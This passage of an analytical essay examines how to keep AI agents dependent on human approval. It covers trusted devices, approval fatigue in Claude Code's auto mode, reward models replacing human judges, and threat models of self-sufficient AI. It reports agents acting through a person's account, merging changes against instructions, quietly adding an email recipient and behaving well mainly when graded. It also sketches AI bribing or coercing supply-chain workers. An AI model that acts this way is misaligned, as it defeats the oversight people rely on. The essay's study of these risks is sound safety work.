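Manji's main proposal is to give each agent its own GitHub identity and count only approvals from accounts that people alone control. Agents could still write changes, comment on them and merge them once a person had approved them. Only people would control the protection settings. Manji adds that a record of who made each decision is weak evidence if an agent can write it, so the record should come through a channel that the agent can't use.

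These proposals are largely untested. Only one of the eight items on Manji's checklist was in place during the study. It makes the merging program check the result of the required test instead of a general status. On 1 October the program had used the general status and recorded four changes as passing, although three had failed the test and the fourth had not started it. Three days after the study ended, agents were still acting through Manji's account.

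The study offers some evidence for putting a rule in the platform instead of in an agent's instructions. In August an agent told to do research and take no action merged two changes, and Manji found out only from a routine query. Of 45 later corrections to agents' behaviour, 35 existed only as written instructions. By contrast, once GitHub's protection stayed on, every merge into the main version met the rule. From 28 September on, GitHub also cancelled 106 approvals because the code had been edited after approval, and nearly all the affected changes were approved again before they were merged. That is a working example of the second condition, that an approval should apply only to what the approver saw.

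An agent also has to know whose approval to accept. For *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had their own email and chat accounts. According to Kodathala and colleagues' summary, one agent twice asked for confirmation before a destructive reset, but both times a non-owner who had requested the reset gave it. In another case, two agents rightly distrusted a message but checked it by asking the owner's account to confirm its own authenticity, even though an impostor might have controlled that account.

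### Credentials out of the agent's reach

Separate accounts are of limited use if the manager approves orders on a laptop that the agent controls. Breckenridge and colleagues prove that no procedure is safe in that situation. The agent sees everything on the screen and can send anything the manager could type. The manager starts with no secret of their own, and the agent would see any password they set up through the laptop. The agent can therefore work out what a yes from the manager would look like and send one, even if the manager says no or never sees the request. Longer codes or extra confirmation steps don't prevent this.

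The way out is a trusted device that the agent doesn't control. Breckenridge and colleagues work out which connections it needs:

- **With the person**, it must either show something the agent can't read or receive something the agent can't fake.
- **With the service**, such as the payment system, it must likewise either receive something the agent can't read or send something the agent can't fake.

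They prove that a device is sufficient if and only if it meets both conditions. A security token with its own screen and keypad qualifies, but a security key with only a button doesn't, because the person has to rely on the laptop to show what they are approving. Codes sent by email or text message don't qualify, and neither do six-digit codes from an authenticator app, because a code isn't tied to a particular action. The researchers have also built a prototype, Countersign, that runs on ordinary phones. It displays the request and, after a biometric check, signs exactly the text on the screen.

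They also define a stronger requirement for people who would like to hand their approvals over to an agent. The device must keep its key secret even from its owner. If Manji's approvals had needed such a key, the agents could not have submitted them, but Manji could still have confirmed each one on the device without reading it. The formal definition allows for this by letting the attacker choose which requests the person approves. It guarantees only that the service accepts no request unless the person was shown it and approved it.

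### Independent information for the approver

Kodathala and colleagues tried to improve what the approver sees. In their design, a gateway on a separate machine intercepts the agent's action and writes the approval request from the action itself. Anything the agent adds appears in a box with a warning not to trust it. The person approves on a phone, and the gateway carries out only the stored action, so the agent can't swap in another one afterwards. The researchers could measure this in eight existing agent systems, and in four of them the action could change after approval.

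Fifteen current language models from nine companies acted as approvers in a test of the design, a job that some systems already give to AI. In one scenario, a user asked an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent quietly added another recipient. When the approvers read the agent's own description, all 15 approved, and one wrote that the action matched the user's request exactly. When they read the gateway's description, all 15 refused. Across all the attacks, the approvers caught 30% with the agent's description and 98% with the gateway's. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test materials.

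This is the best-tested remedy, and the improvement is very large. The owner of a Link wallet also reads a description that the agent writes, so the result seems relevant to products already on sale. But none of the approvers were people. A person who has already approved thirty requests that morning may not read every line of the next one, as a language model does. In trials with a simulated human approver, agents that flooded it with requests still succeeded between 45% and 60% of the time.

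The researchers also found that approving on a second device added nothing measurable over a trustworthy confirmation on the agent's own machine. Breckenridge and colleagues require a device out of the agent's reach, but they made different assumptions. In the experiments, the confirmation came from software that the agent could not tamper with. If the agent might take over the whole machine, that software can't be trusted and a separate device is necessary. A company that can't rule this out probably needs both the separate device and the independent description.

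Even from an accurate description, the manager learns only what the agent is about to do, and an order can have the right supplier, amount and address and still be bad. Both of Manji's engineers said that their reviews had mattered when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data. One ran a test five times, and it failed three times although the automatic check had passed. A manager approving an order of computers would need a similar outside check, perhaps a count of the machines already in the storeroom or a quote from a supplier that the agent didn't choose.

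## Whether people will keep supplying the input

An approval gate protects very little if its operators become inattentive or switch it off. In 2023, Schulman proposed a rule to make it hard to approve actions without thinking. Before any consequential action, such as making a large payment or firing someone, an AI model would have to ask a person. That person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, not just press "okay". The model might have to teach them the background first, and perhaps give them a quiz. Schulman calls this a leash, though he admits the word is slightly off because the model itself would enforce the rule.

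He thought developers could start on this straight away, since an assistant that asks before spending money or handing over a password is also harder to trick. He also raised two objections to the idea. The first was that asking slows work down, so there would be a lot of pressure to drop the rule. The second, which he considered the most serious, was that regulators would use it too much. New York's subway trains still have conductors because the conductors' union lobbied to keep them, and people in every occupation could press for a similar rule that keeps AI out of their jobs. Everyone would then lose many of the benefits of AI.

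The example of the conductors also suggests that a costly human input can last when somebody with a stake in it defends it. But a union or a law can keep people in a job without making them attentive.

The quiz is meant to secure that attention, and it takes time. Suppose the purchasing agent sends its manager 40 requests a day, and each explanation and quiz takes ten minutes:

40 × 10 minutes = 6 hours 40 minutes

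Three requests a day would take the manager half an hour. The requirement is therefore practical only if few actions count as consequential, and anyone in a hurry has a reason to shorten the list of those actions. The agent would also write both the lesson and the quiz, so a manager could get full marks for learning a misleading account of the order.

### How users of a coding agent handle approvals

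In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for permission before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. By June, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. That share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks, and many of the rules were broad enough to allow almost any command.

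A 97% approval rate could still reflect careful reading, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of prompts if one in a hundred were dangerous. To test whether people notice danger, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. An automated check that uses an AI model to review each action blocked 89% of the same commands.

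| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, which is less than one percentage point more than the automated check alone. The testers tended to miss the same commands as the automated check. They refused 15% of the commands it blocked, but only 5% of those it missed.

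The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check was equally accurate throughout. This fits *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve after many requests. However, each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures compare different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been approving them quickly from the start.

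There is good reason to doubt that 13.6% is the rate for ordinary work. Anthropic sells the product and was arguing for changing it. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so a bad command couldn't destroy anything they cared about. They knew somebody was evaluating them, but not on what. A developer would probably be more careful with their own project, though the study doesn't show how much more.

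The 89% also applies to commands that Anthropic describes as clearly dangerous. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported a harder test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than an employee wanted. The automated check missed 17% of them. Anthropic wrote that switching to it is "arguably a regression" for somebody who carefully reviews every action.

Evidence from ordinary use agrees with the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those under the automated check. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because an AI model graded the harm and the sessions weren't randomly assigned to a mode. Willison, an outside developer, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that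 confirmation fatigue is real and that constant prompts don't make people safe. He also points out that the check missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

Outside researchers have found much the same habits. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. So did 61% of those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes. Knowing the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents, which they did because heavy users may both hear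 of more incidents and approve more. The habits were self-reported, and the sample wasn't representative.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Missing or poorly informed user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run a setup script also approves whatever code the script contains.

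*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. A company could therefore be wrong to take a long run of approvals as a sign that its staff trust the agent.

### The change of default

Anthropic responded by making the automated check the default. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans started in *auto mode*, in which the check reviews risky actions in the user's place (Hall 2026, *PSA*). If the check blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps.

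Manual mode is still available, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends it for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. Users and organizations can also mark particular tools so that Claude always asks before using them. But the agent used to wait for a person by default, and now it does so mainly for people who choose that setting.

Both the safety figures and commercial interest supported this change. Anthropic reports that teams and businesses using auto mode produce about 25% more code changes. The payroll company Gusto, a customer, adopted it because permission fatigue was pushing engineers towards skipping the checks entirely. This is the pressure Schulman expected, and it led to the change without anyone arguing that human approval was worthless in principle. Users had already weakened the requirement, so replacing it looked like an improvement in safety.

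### Fewer and larger decisions

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A developer can often tell from a plan that Claude has misunderstood the task, but needs much more effort to work out what one command partway through the task will do. Some coding agents already ask people to approve a plan instead of each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that plans and displays of edited lines give people the most information, but most approval prompts in products show only a raw command.

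The 39% is encouraging because it shows that people do refuse when they have something they can judge. It doesn't show that they would catch a dangerous plan. Users may reject plans because they dislike the approach or have thought of something else they want, and Anthropic hasn't reported a test with planted dangerous plans. Approval also doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow the plan.

Asking people for input less often doesn't by itself make them careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. Another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never"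 for each of four kinds of action, including spending money and deleting things.

The group that decided every action blocked about 60% of the overreach, and the group with standing rules blocked about 40%. The rules group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, which put off the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the overreach it was asked about. The group without rules approved 40% of the same seven actions, even though it saw about 18 prompts instead of 11. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the study can't establish this. Part of the rules group also joined after the original random assignment had ended.

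The people who decided every action blocked far more than Anthropic's testers did. The two studies measured different things, since an unwanted lounge pass is easier to recognize than a harmful shell command. Still, a session of 18 plainly worded prompts is much easier to review than dozens of technical ones.

Larger decisions have their own weakness, because an agent can steer them. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to study data with a coding agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. On each of four choices about method, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. The analysts, who didn't know about the coin flip, chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence.

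Both options were reasonable, so following the agent wasn't a mistake. But people were there to make exactly these judgement calls, and coin flips had largely settled them. When the analysts explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, only 15% mentioned the agent, and more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. A manager who spent half an hour discussing an order with the purchasing agent might likewise come away with a sincere, well-argued opinion that came from the agent.

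The best size for a decision therefore lies between the two extremes. Farquhar and colleagues recommended steps small enough for an overseer to judge accurately, which is a reason not to approve "equip the new office" in one go. But forty separate requests could cause approval fatigue. A company could group orders that belong together, such as the computers, desks and phones for one team, and have the manager judge each group against a budget that someone other than the agent drew up.

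### How overseeing agents weakens the overseer

Even a well-designed request needs somebody able to judge it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that using agents weakens this ability, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". The idea goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an irony of automation in 1983: as a machine does more, its operators practise less and know less about what it is doing, so they are less prepared when they have to take over.

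Mitchell and colleagues describe several ways this happens. In *automation bias*, people accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. In *anchoring*, they are more likely to agree with a recommendation if they see it before forming their own view. Overseers also lose track of the situation when they only watch, and lose skill in work they no longer do. If the purchasing agent had chosen every supplier for two years, the manager might no longer know what a fair price looks like, and a new manager might never have learned.

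Training can make this worse. Wen and colleagues found that feedback from judges who made mistakes led to convincing wrong answers, and here the judges also get worse over time. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible loop in which the agent learns to write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, the manager checks even less, and the next round of training uses poorer feedback. They haven't measured the full loop in a deployed agent. The evidence for lasting damage to people's skills is also still preliminary.

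The volume of AI output is better documented. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, the company's agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical staff half of their working week, so even a conscientious employee would have to skip most of it.

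Mitchell and colleagues suggest a long list of remedies, which fall into a few groups:

- **Make people think before they see the answer.** A manager could write down a reasonable price before the agent shows its quote, which guards against anchoring.
- **Test the reviewers.** The company could plant known errors among the requests and give reviewers a break or more training if they miss them.
- **Protect attention and skill.** Reviewers could take enforced breaks, rotate between tasks, and regularly do the work without AI.
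- **Give reviewers a reason to refuse.** The reviewer should not be someone who benefits when the order goes through, or who has to meet a target for the number of approvals.

Planted errors seem especially useful because a small number can reveal a lot. Suppose a company plants five bad orders and requires the manager to catch at least four. A manager who catches 90% of bad orders passes 92% of the time:

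0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 0.92

A manager who catches 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, passes about once in 650 tests, and the company learns this before a real disaster. But planted orders have to look like real ones. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that timing people's reviews or recording their mistakes is workplace surveillance. They cite early evidence that people dislike systems that make them think harder, so a product with these features may lose customers to one without them.

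One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page to read, whereas an agent stops partway through a long plan to ask for permission to act, which demands much more of the person. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but reply that an explanation gives a tired person one more thing to read, and that it can be wrong or anchor the person's judgment.

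### Relaxing approvals as agents prove reliable

An international group of researchers, officials and AI companies that met in Singapore in May 2026 also concluded that people can't approve every action an agent takes on a long task. The group would have people decide at set points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. It would relax the approvals only as an agent demonstrates that it is reliable.

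This is how companies treat new employees, and it puts scarce attention where it is most useful. The difficulty is what counts as a demonstration. By a common rule of thumb, if a bad event hasn't occurred in *n* independent trials, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*. This assumes that someone would have noticed the event. If reviewers catch only some of the bad orders, the limit becomes

highest plausible rate of bad orders = 3 / (number of orders × share of bad orders that reviewers catch)

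Suppose a manager reviews 300 of the purchasing agent's orders and finds nothing wrong. If the manager catches every bad order, the share of bad orders is probably below 3/300, or 1%. If the manager catches only 13.6% of them, the share could be as high as about 7%. The less carefully people review, the cleaner an agent's record looks, and the sooner the company will want to relax its approvals.

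An agent may also behave well only because people are checking, much as the late snapshot of o3 kept its promises mainly when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Companies would do better to judge reliability from planted tests and independent audits than from approval rates.

Relaxing approvals may also be hard to reverse. If an agent starts making worse choices after a year without review, the company needs a manager who can recognize a bad order, but its managers may be out of practice by then. Even if every decision to relax is correct, people will supply less and less input, so the agent's dependence on them won't be preserved.

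### Whether a better automated check is a loss

The case for replacing the human check is strong for preventing accidents. Of the planted commands, the automated check caught 800 that people approved and allowed 6 that people caught. It doesn't get tired, and it gave users who had switched the prompts off a check where they had none. Anthropic also removes the agent's own explanations from the check's input so that the agent can't persuade it to approve something, a protection that human approvers usually lack. In Anthropic's tests, including the explanations made the check less accurate.

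But catching known dangers is only part of an approval gate's purpose. The check applies rules about things like destroying data or sending it outside the company, while a person can refuse for any reason, including one nobody thought to write down. The manager may know that the office is about to close, or may have changed their mind about the agent. A check that spotted dangerous orders perfectly would still let through a harmless one that the manager didn't want.

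Anthropic's own error analysis supports this distinction. In most of the misses it examined from the harder test, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed. One user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the check counted this as permission to overwrite the project's history. A better model would presumably make fewer of these mistakes. But whether the user agreed is a fact about the user, and asking the user is the surest way to establish it.

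Defenders of auto mode can reply that most people weren't using their power to refuse anyway. Users can still reject a plan, write their own rules, or interrupt the agent. Wu and colleagues cite usage records in which experienced Claude Code users use automatic approval more often but also interrupt more often, so these users may be choosing when to intervene instead of giving up control.

This is a fair defence of auto mode as supervision, but a person can interrupt the agent only if they are watching. Under the old arrangement, the agent stopped if nobody was. In auto mode, it continues until it finishes or until the check has blocked it three times in a row or twenty times in a session, when it asks a person. Before then, each block rules out one action and the agent looks for another route, which Anthropic instructs it to make a safer path and not a way around the block. Even so, a manager's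 refusal can end a whole purchase, while an agent that is blocked may just take the nearest action that the check allows.

The trade therefore looks worthwhile for routine commands, where human approval had become almost a formality and most mistakes are recoverable. It is a loss where the approval was meant to keep the system from acting without a person's consent, because an accurate automated check is no substitute for that consent. The purchasing company could let an automated check handle orders for paper and keyboards, and withhold the card number for anything above $20,000 until the manager has decided. If that left three decisions a day, the manager would have time for something like Schulman's quiz. Anthropic makes a similar exception, advising users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

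## Whether what people supply can be replaced

A manager who reads three large orders a day and thinks about each one supplies real judgement, but the company may still find a cheaper substitute for it. The company can do this without forging approvals or breaching security, and the people who arrange it usually see it as an ordinary improvement.

### Models that stand in for human judges

AI has replaced human judgements more than anything else people supply, because models can learn to predict them. An early case was the series of experiments that included the robot hand hovering in front of its ball. People rated less than 1% of what the programs did. Their choices between video clips were used to train a second program, called a *reward model*, to predict which clip a person would prefer, and its predictions served as the reward.

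OpenAI later used reward models to teach language models to follow instructions. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that the reward model predicted the choices of the people who had trained it 72% of the time, and other people's choices 70% of the time. Both figures are close to the rate at which the people agreed with one another, which was about 73%.

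Their disagreement limits how well any model can do. Suppose that every comparison has a better answer and that each person picks it with probability *p*. Two people then agree with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.73, which gives *p* = 0.84

On the simple assumption that one answer is always better, even a model that always picked it would match a given person only 84% of the time. Disagreement between people would then account for more than half of the reward model's errors.

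A reward model still learns from human ratings. *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022), from Anthropic, removed people from part of that step as well. A language model judged which of two answers was less harmful according to a short list of principles written by the researchers, while people still rated how helpful the answers were. *RLAIF* (Lee et al., 2023) compared AI feedback with human feedback on summaries. People preferred the summaries of a model trained on AI feedback to those of a model trained on neither kind 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained on human feedback. When people compared the two trained models directly, they had no preference. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2023), GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons, excluding ties, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%.

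Those models are several generations old and far less capable than today's, but some of the failures don't come from a lack of ability. A reward model, which predicts human ratings, is accurate on the kind of answer it learned from, but training another model against it pushes that model towards other kinds of answers. When Stiennon and colleagues (2020) trained a model to summarize text, the reward model's score kept rising as they trained harder against it, while people's opinion of the summaries eventually fell. AI judges also have consistent biases, such as favouring longer answers or the answer presented first, and a model in training can learn to exploit these.

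A high agreement rate can also hide errors in the cases that matter. If the manager approves 95% of orders, a program that approves everything will agree with the manager 95% of the time but be wrong about every order the manager would have refused. A company that wants to know whether a model can replace its manager should therefore look only at the refusals, and it may have very few of them.

No model can predict the manager's refusals when they depend on facts outside the record, such as the plan to close an office. The rest of the manager's input follows a pattern that a model can learn, and after that, more input of that kind adds nothing, as in the problem of fully updated deference.

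### People's share of AI research

AI companies are also replacing human labour in the research that produces their next systems. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although parts of the work were becoming automated. AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

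The 88% is the share of changes that involve a person, and it doesn't measure how much work the person does. Suppose a team makes 100 changes, 88 of which need four hours of human work each. If better tools cut that to ten minutes each, the human work falls from 352 hours to about 15, but the share of changes that need a person is still 88%. That share could also understate what people contribute if people spend those ten minutes deciding what the change should do.

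In November, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). In recursive self-improvement, AI helps to design, train and debug its successors. Both statements can be true, since AI can help a great deal with each step while people still have to connect the steps.

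Outsiders have little chance of settling how much AI research still depends on people. METR had unusually good access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Even those who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues report that observers are similarly split. Some take AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software.

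Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is in the first group. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) reluctantly estimates a chance of over 60% that an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028. If he is right, AI research depends on people only because models are still too weak to do it alone, and that dependence will disappear as they improve. Nobody designed the 88% as a safeguard. A company that wanted to use it as one would have to keep people at some step after models could do it without them, while its competitors did not.

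### Power, chips and repair

Physical work looks harder to replace. Peter Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports on a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found scientists use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. AI systems also need chips and electricity, which depend on miners, engineers and repair crews.

Cotra, a researcher at METR, defines the point at which this dependence would end. A *self-sufficient AI population* is a set of AI systems, with the chips, power plants and robots that support them, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The systems would have to make constant repairs just to keep running. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, construct buildings and find new sources of power.

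Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee disagrees in an interview, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* He puts the chance of it happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree partly about what holds robots back. Cotra suspects the main problem is their software, which is improving quickly. Factories already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, so better software might make many existing bodies useful. Lee thinks good enough bodies are a long way off. A human hand is full of touch sensors and heals after a cut, and a human body can work for decades. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week isn't worth buying, however good its software is. He also points to Starship, whose delivery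 robots seemed ready to spread everywhere when he visited six years earlier. The robots worked, and the company has grown a lot, but they still aren't everywhere.

Lee's other argument concerns knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, even with the machines and textbooks left behind. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on that work because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently general system could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and learn by trial and error. Her reply is stronger for chip factories, where demand already exceeds supply, than for the many obscure jobs further up the supply chain, which nobody has much reason to automate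 separately. She expects general-purpose robots to take over those jobs.

Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest, because a cheap specialized robot with a human beside it will usually be a better choice than a humanoid robot. A mine in Chile, for example, would still need someone there. This seems to describe automation so far fairly well, and it would keep automation dependent on people for a long time without anyone intending it.

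But the number of people an AI system needs affects how much control its dependence would give them. Cotra guesses that AI systems today need tens of millions of humans, and she would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track the number as it shrinks. If it fell to a few thousand, an AI system could bribe or coerce that many. A larger group would be harder to bribe or coerce, but tens of millions of people who each work for a wage can't easily agree to stop working.

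People can also supply labour without supplying judgement. Lee thinks that an AI could in theory run a society of willing people who wear cameras and earpieces and do as they are told, a decade or more before robots could do everything. He hopes that people would refuse. Such a system would depend completely on human labour, but the workers would decide nothing. A material dependence works as a safeguard only if the people who do the repairs know what they are keeping running and are free to stop.

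Designers could try to preserve this dependence, for instance by letting only people maintain power plants. Cotra's definition covers that case because it concerns what AI systems actually run, not just what they could run. She doubts the restraint would last because she expects AI companies and chip manufacturers to race to automate their own production as soon as they can.

### Institutions that need people

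The same reasoning applies to whole societies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they can't run without them. People influence these systems explicitly, through actions such as voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems need their labour, taxes and cooperation. A government that relies on taxing its citizens' wages has a reason to keep them healthy and educated, and one that needs soldiers can't do what its soldiers would refuse to do.

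If AI does the work, people lose their implicit influence first. Their explicit influence may then weaken too, because a government or company that no longer needs people has less reason to protect their votes or care about keeping them as customers. Changes in one system can speed up changes in another, as when firms that have replaced their workers use the profits to shape politics. On this account, people could lose influence permanently even if no AI system is hostile, no single advance is dramatic, and each replacement is sensible by itself.

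*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this scenario and a related one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh for leaving out mechanisms that their conclusions need, and points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The first criticism has some merit, because showing that institutions would have less reason to serve people doesn't show that they would stop, or how quickly.

Some groups already have influence without supplying much labour. Pensioners in rich democracies get generous public support because they vote and most workers expect to be pensioners one day. The evidence from states funded by oil instead of taxes is mixed. Many are autocracies, which fits the argument, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests strong institutions can outlast the need that helped to create them. However, Norway's government still needs Norwegians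 to staff its police and army, so its case doesn't show what happens when a state needs nobody.

For engineered dependence, the argument implies that a required input gives people bargaining power as well as a way to stop one system from acting. The purchasing manager whose signature the company needs has leverage to object to other things too, but loses that leverage if the job goes.

### Bacteria that need a laboratory nutrient

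Biologists have built organisms that depend on something people supply, and have counted how often the dependence fails. An *auxotroph* is an organism that can't make a substance it needs and has to get it from its surroundings. *Auxotrophy to Xeno-DNA*, a review of the field, dates the first one built for safety to 1977, when Curtiss and colleagues made a strain of the bacterium *E. coli* that had to be supplied with two substances and so should die if it left the laboratory.

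Researchers measure these designs by *escape frequency*, the share of cells that survive without the supply. They usually put a known number of cells on a plate that lacks the nutrient and count the colonies that grow. The US National Institutes of Health sets a limit of one escape in 100 million cells, according to *A robust yeast biocontainment system with two-layered regulation switch*.

*Multilayered genetic safeguards limit growth of microorganisms to defined environments* describes some of the general weaknesses of simple dependences. The nutrient may exist in nature, or neighbouring microbes may leak it, and then the cell no longer needs the laboratory. Designers can instead make an essential gene switch on only when a supplied chemical is present, but the gene may still produce a little protein without the chemical, and that can be enough. Other designs give the cell a toxin that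 kills it unless people supply the right chemical, but a mutation that breaks the toxin ends the cell's need for that chemical. This last design resembles a spending limit in an AI agent's software, because both add a check to something that would work well without it.

In 2015 two teams instead made bacteria that lacked a working part. Their designs rely on how genes encode proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which ordinary life uses about 20 kinds, and a gene lists them in three-letter words. One word, TAG, normally means "stop". Earlier researchers had replaced every TAG in a strain of *E. coli* with another stop word, which freed TAG for a new use. The teams added machinery that reads TAG as a synthetic amino acid, which the cell can't make and which doesn't occur in nature.

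Rovner and colleagues put TAG into the genes for 22 essential proteins. Without the synthetic amino acid, the cell can't finish the protein and dies. *Recent advances in synthetic biosafety* reports that several strains with one altered protein grew almost normally with the amino acid, and that fewer than about one cell in a million survived without it. The team then altered three essential proteins in a single strain and found no survivors among roughly 100 billion cells after a week on plates or 20 days in liquid without the amino acid.

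Mandell and colleagues changed the proteins more deeply, using a computer to redesign the cores of essential enzymes around a bulky synthetic amino acid. An ordinary amino acid in the same place would leave a gap, and the enzyme wouldn't hold together, so a mutation that swapped the TAG for a normal word would usually not help the cell. The team also found no escapes in strains with three redesigned enzymes, in tests that could have detected about two in a trillion.

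Later results vary widely with the design. *An engineered bacterium auxotrophic for an unnatural amino acid* describes cells that carry a toxin and can make the antidote only with a supplied amino acid. One cell escaped for every 71,000 divisions. *A modular toolkit for theophylline-dependent synthetic auxotrophs via riboswitch-gated essential genes* describes 18 strains that each need the asthma drug theophylline to produce one essential protein. *Titrating bacterial growth and chemical biosynthesis* reports the use of a synthetic amino acid in a different species, *Bacillus subtilis*.

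| Design | Escapes per billion cells |
|---|---|
| Toxin with a supplied antidote | about 14,000 (per billion divisions) |
| One essential gene that needs theophylline | 1,800 to 29,000, mostly the limit of what the test could detect |
| One essential protein that needs a synthetic amino acid | fewer than about 1,000 |
| US ceiling | 10 |
| *Bacillus subtilis* that needs a synthetic amino acid | fewer than 0.4 |
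| Three essential proteins that need a synthetic amino acid | none found in about 100 billion cells |

So an optimizer with billions of attempts has failed to get around a required input, at least for weeks at a time. This counts against the strongest pessimistic claim, that every such requirement will fail under enough pressure. It also suggests that a dependence is more likely to last when the input has no other source and several essential parts need it to work.

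### The arithmetic of two locks

A calculation with made-up but realistic numbers shows why the third protein helped so much. Suppose one lock fails in one cell out of a million, and a culture contains a billion cells:

one lock: 1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000 escapes

two independent locks: 1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.001 escapes

With two locks, a laboratory could expect one escape in a thousand cultures of a billion cells each. A billion cells fit in about a millilitre of dense culture, so a 1,000-litre tank holds about a million times as many, and about 1,000 of them would escape two locks. A third independent lock would reduce the expected number of escapes to 0.001 per tank.

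The multiplication depends on two assumptions. One is that nothing opens both locks at once. Suppose a single mutation did that in one cell out of 100 million:

1,000,000,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 10 escapes

That is 10,000 times as many as the two independent locks would allow, and making either lock stronger wouldn't help. Rovner and colleagues faced a shared weakness of this kind. All their locks used the word TAG, so a cell could get past several of them if one of its ordinary decoding molecules mutated to read TAG as an ordinary amino acid. They deleted the spare copies of one such molecule, leaving a copy the cell needed for its normal work. Two human key holders also share a weakness if they read the same misleading description.

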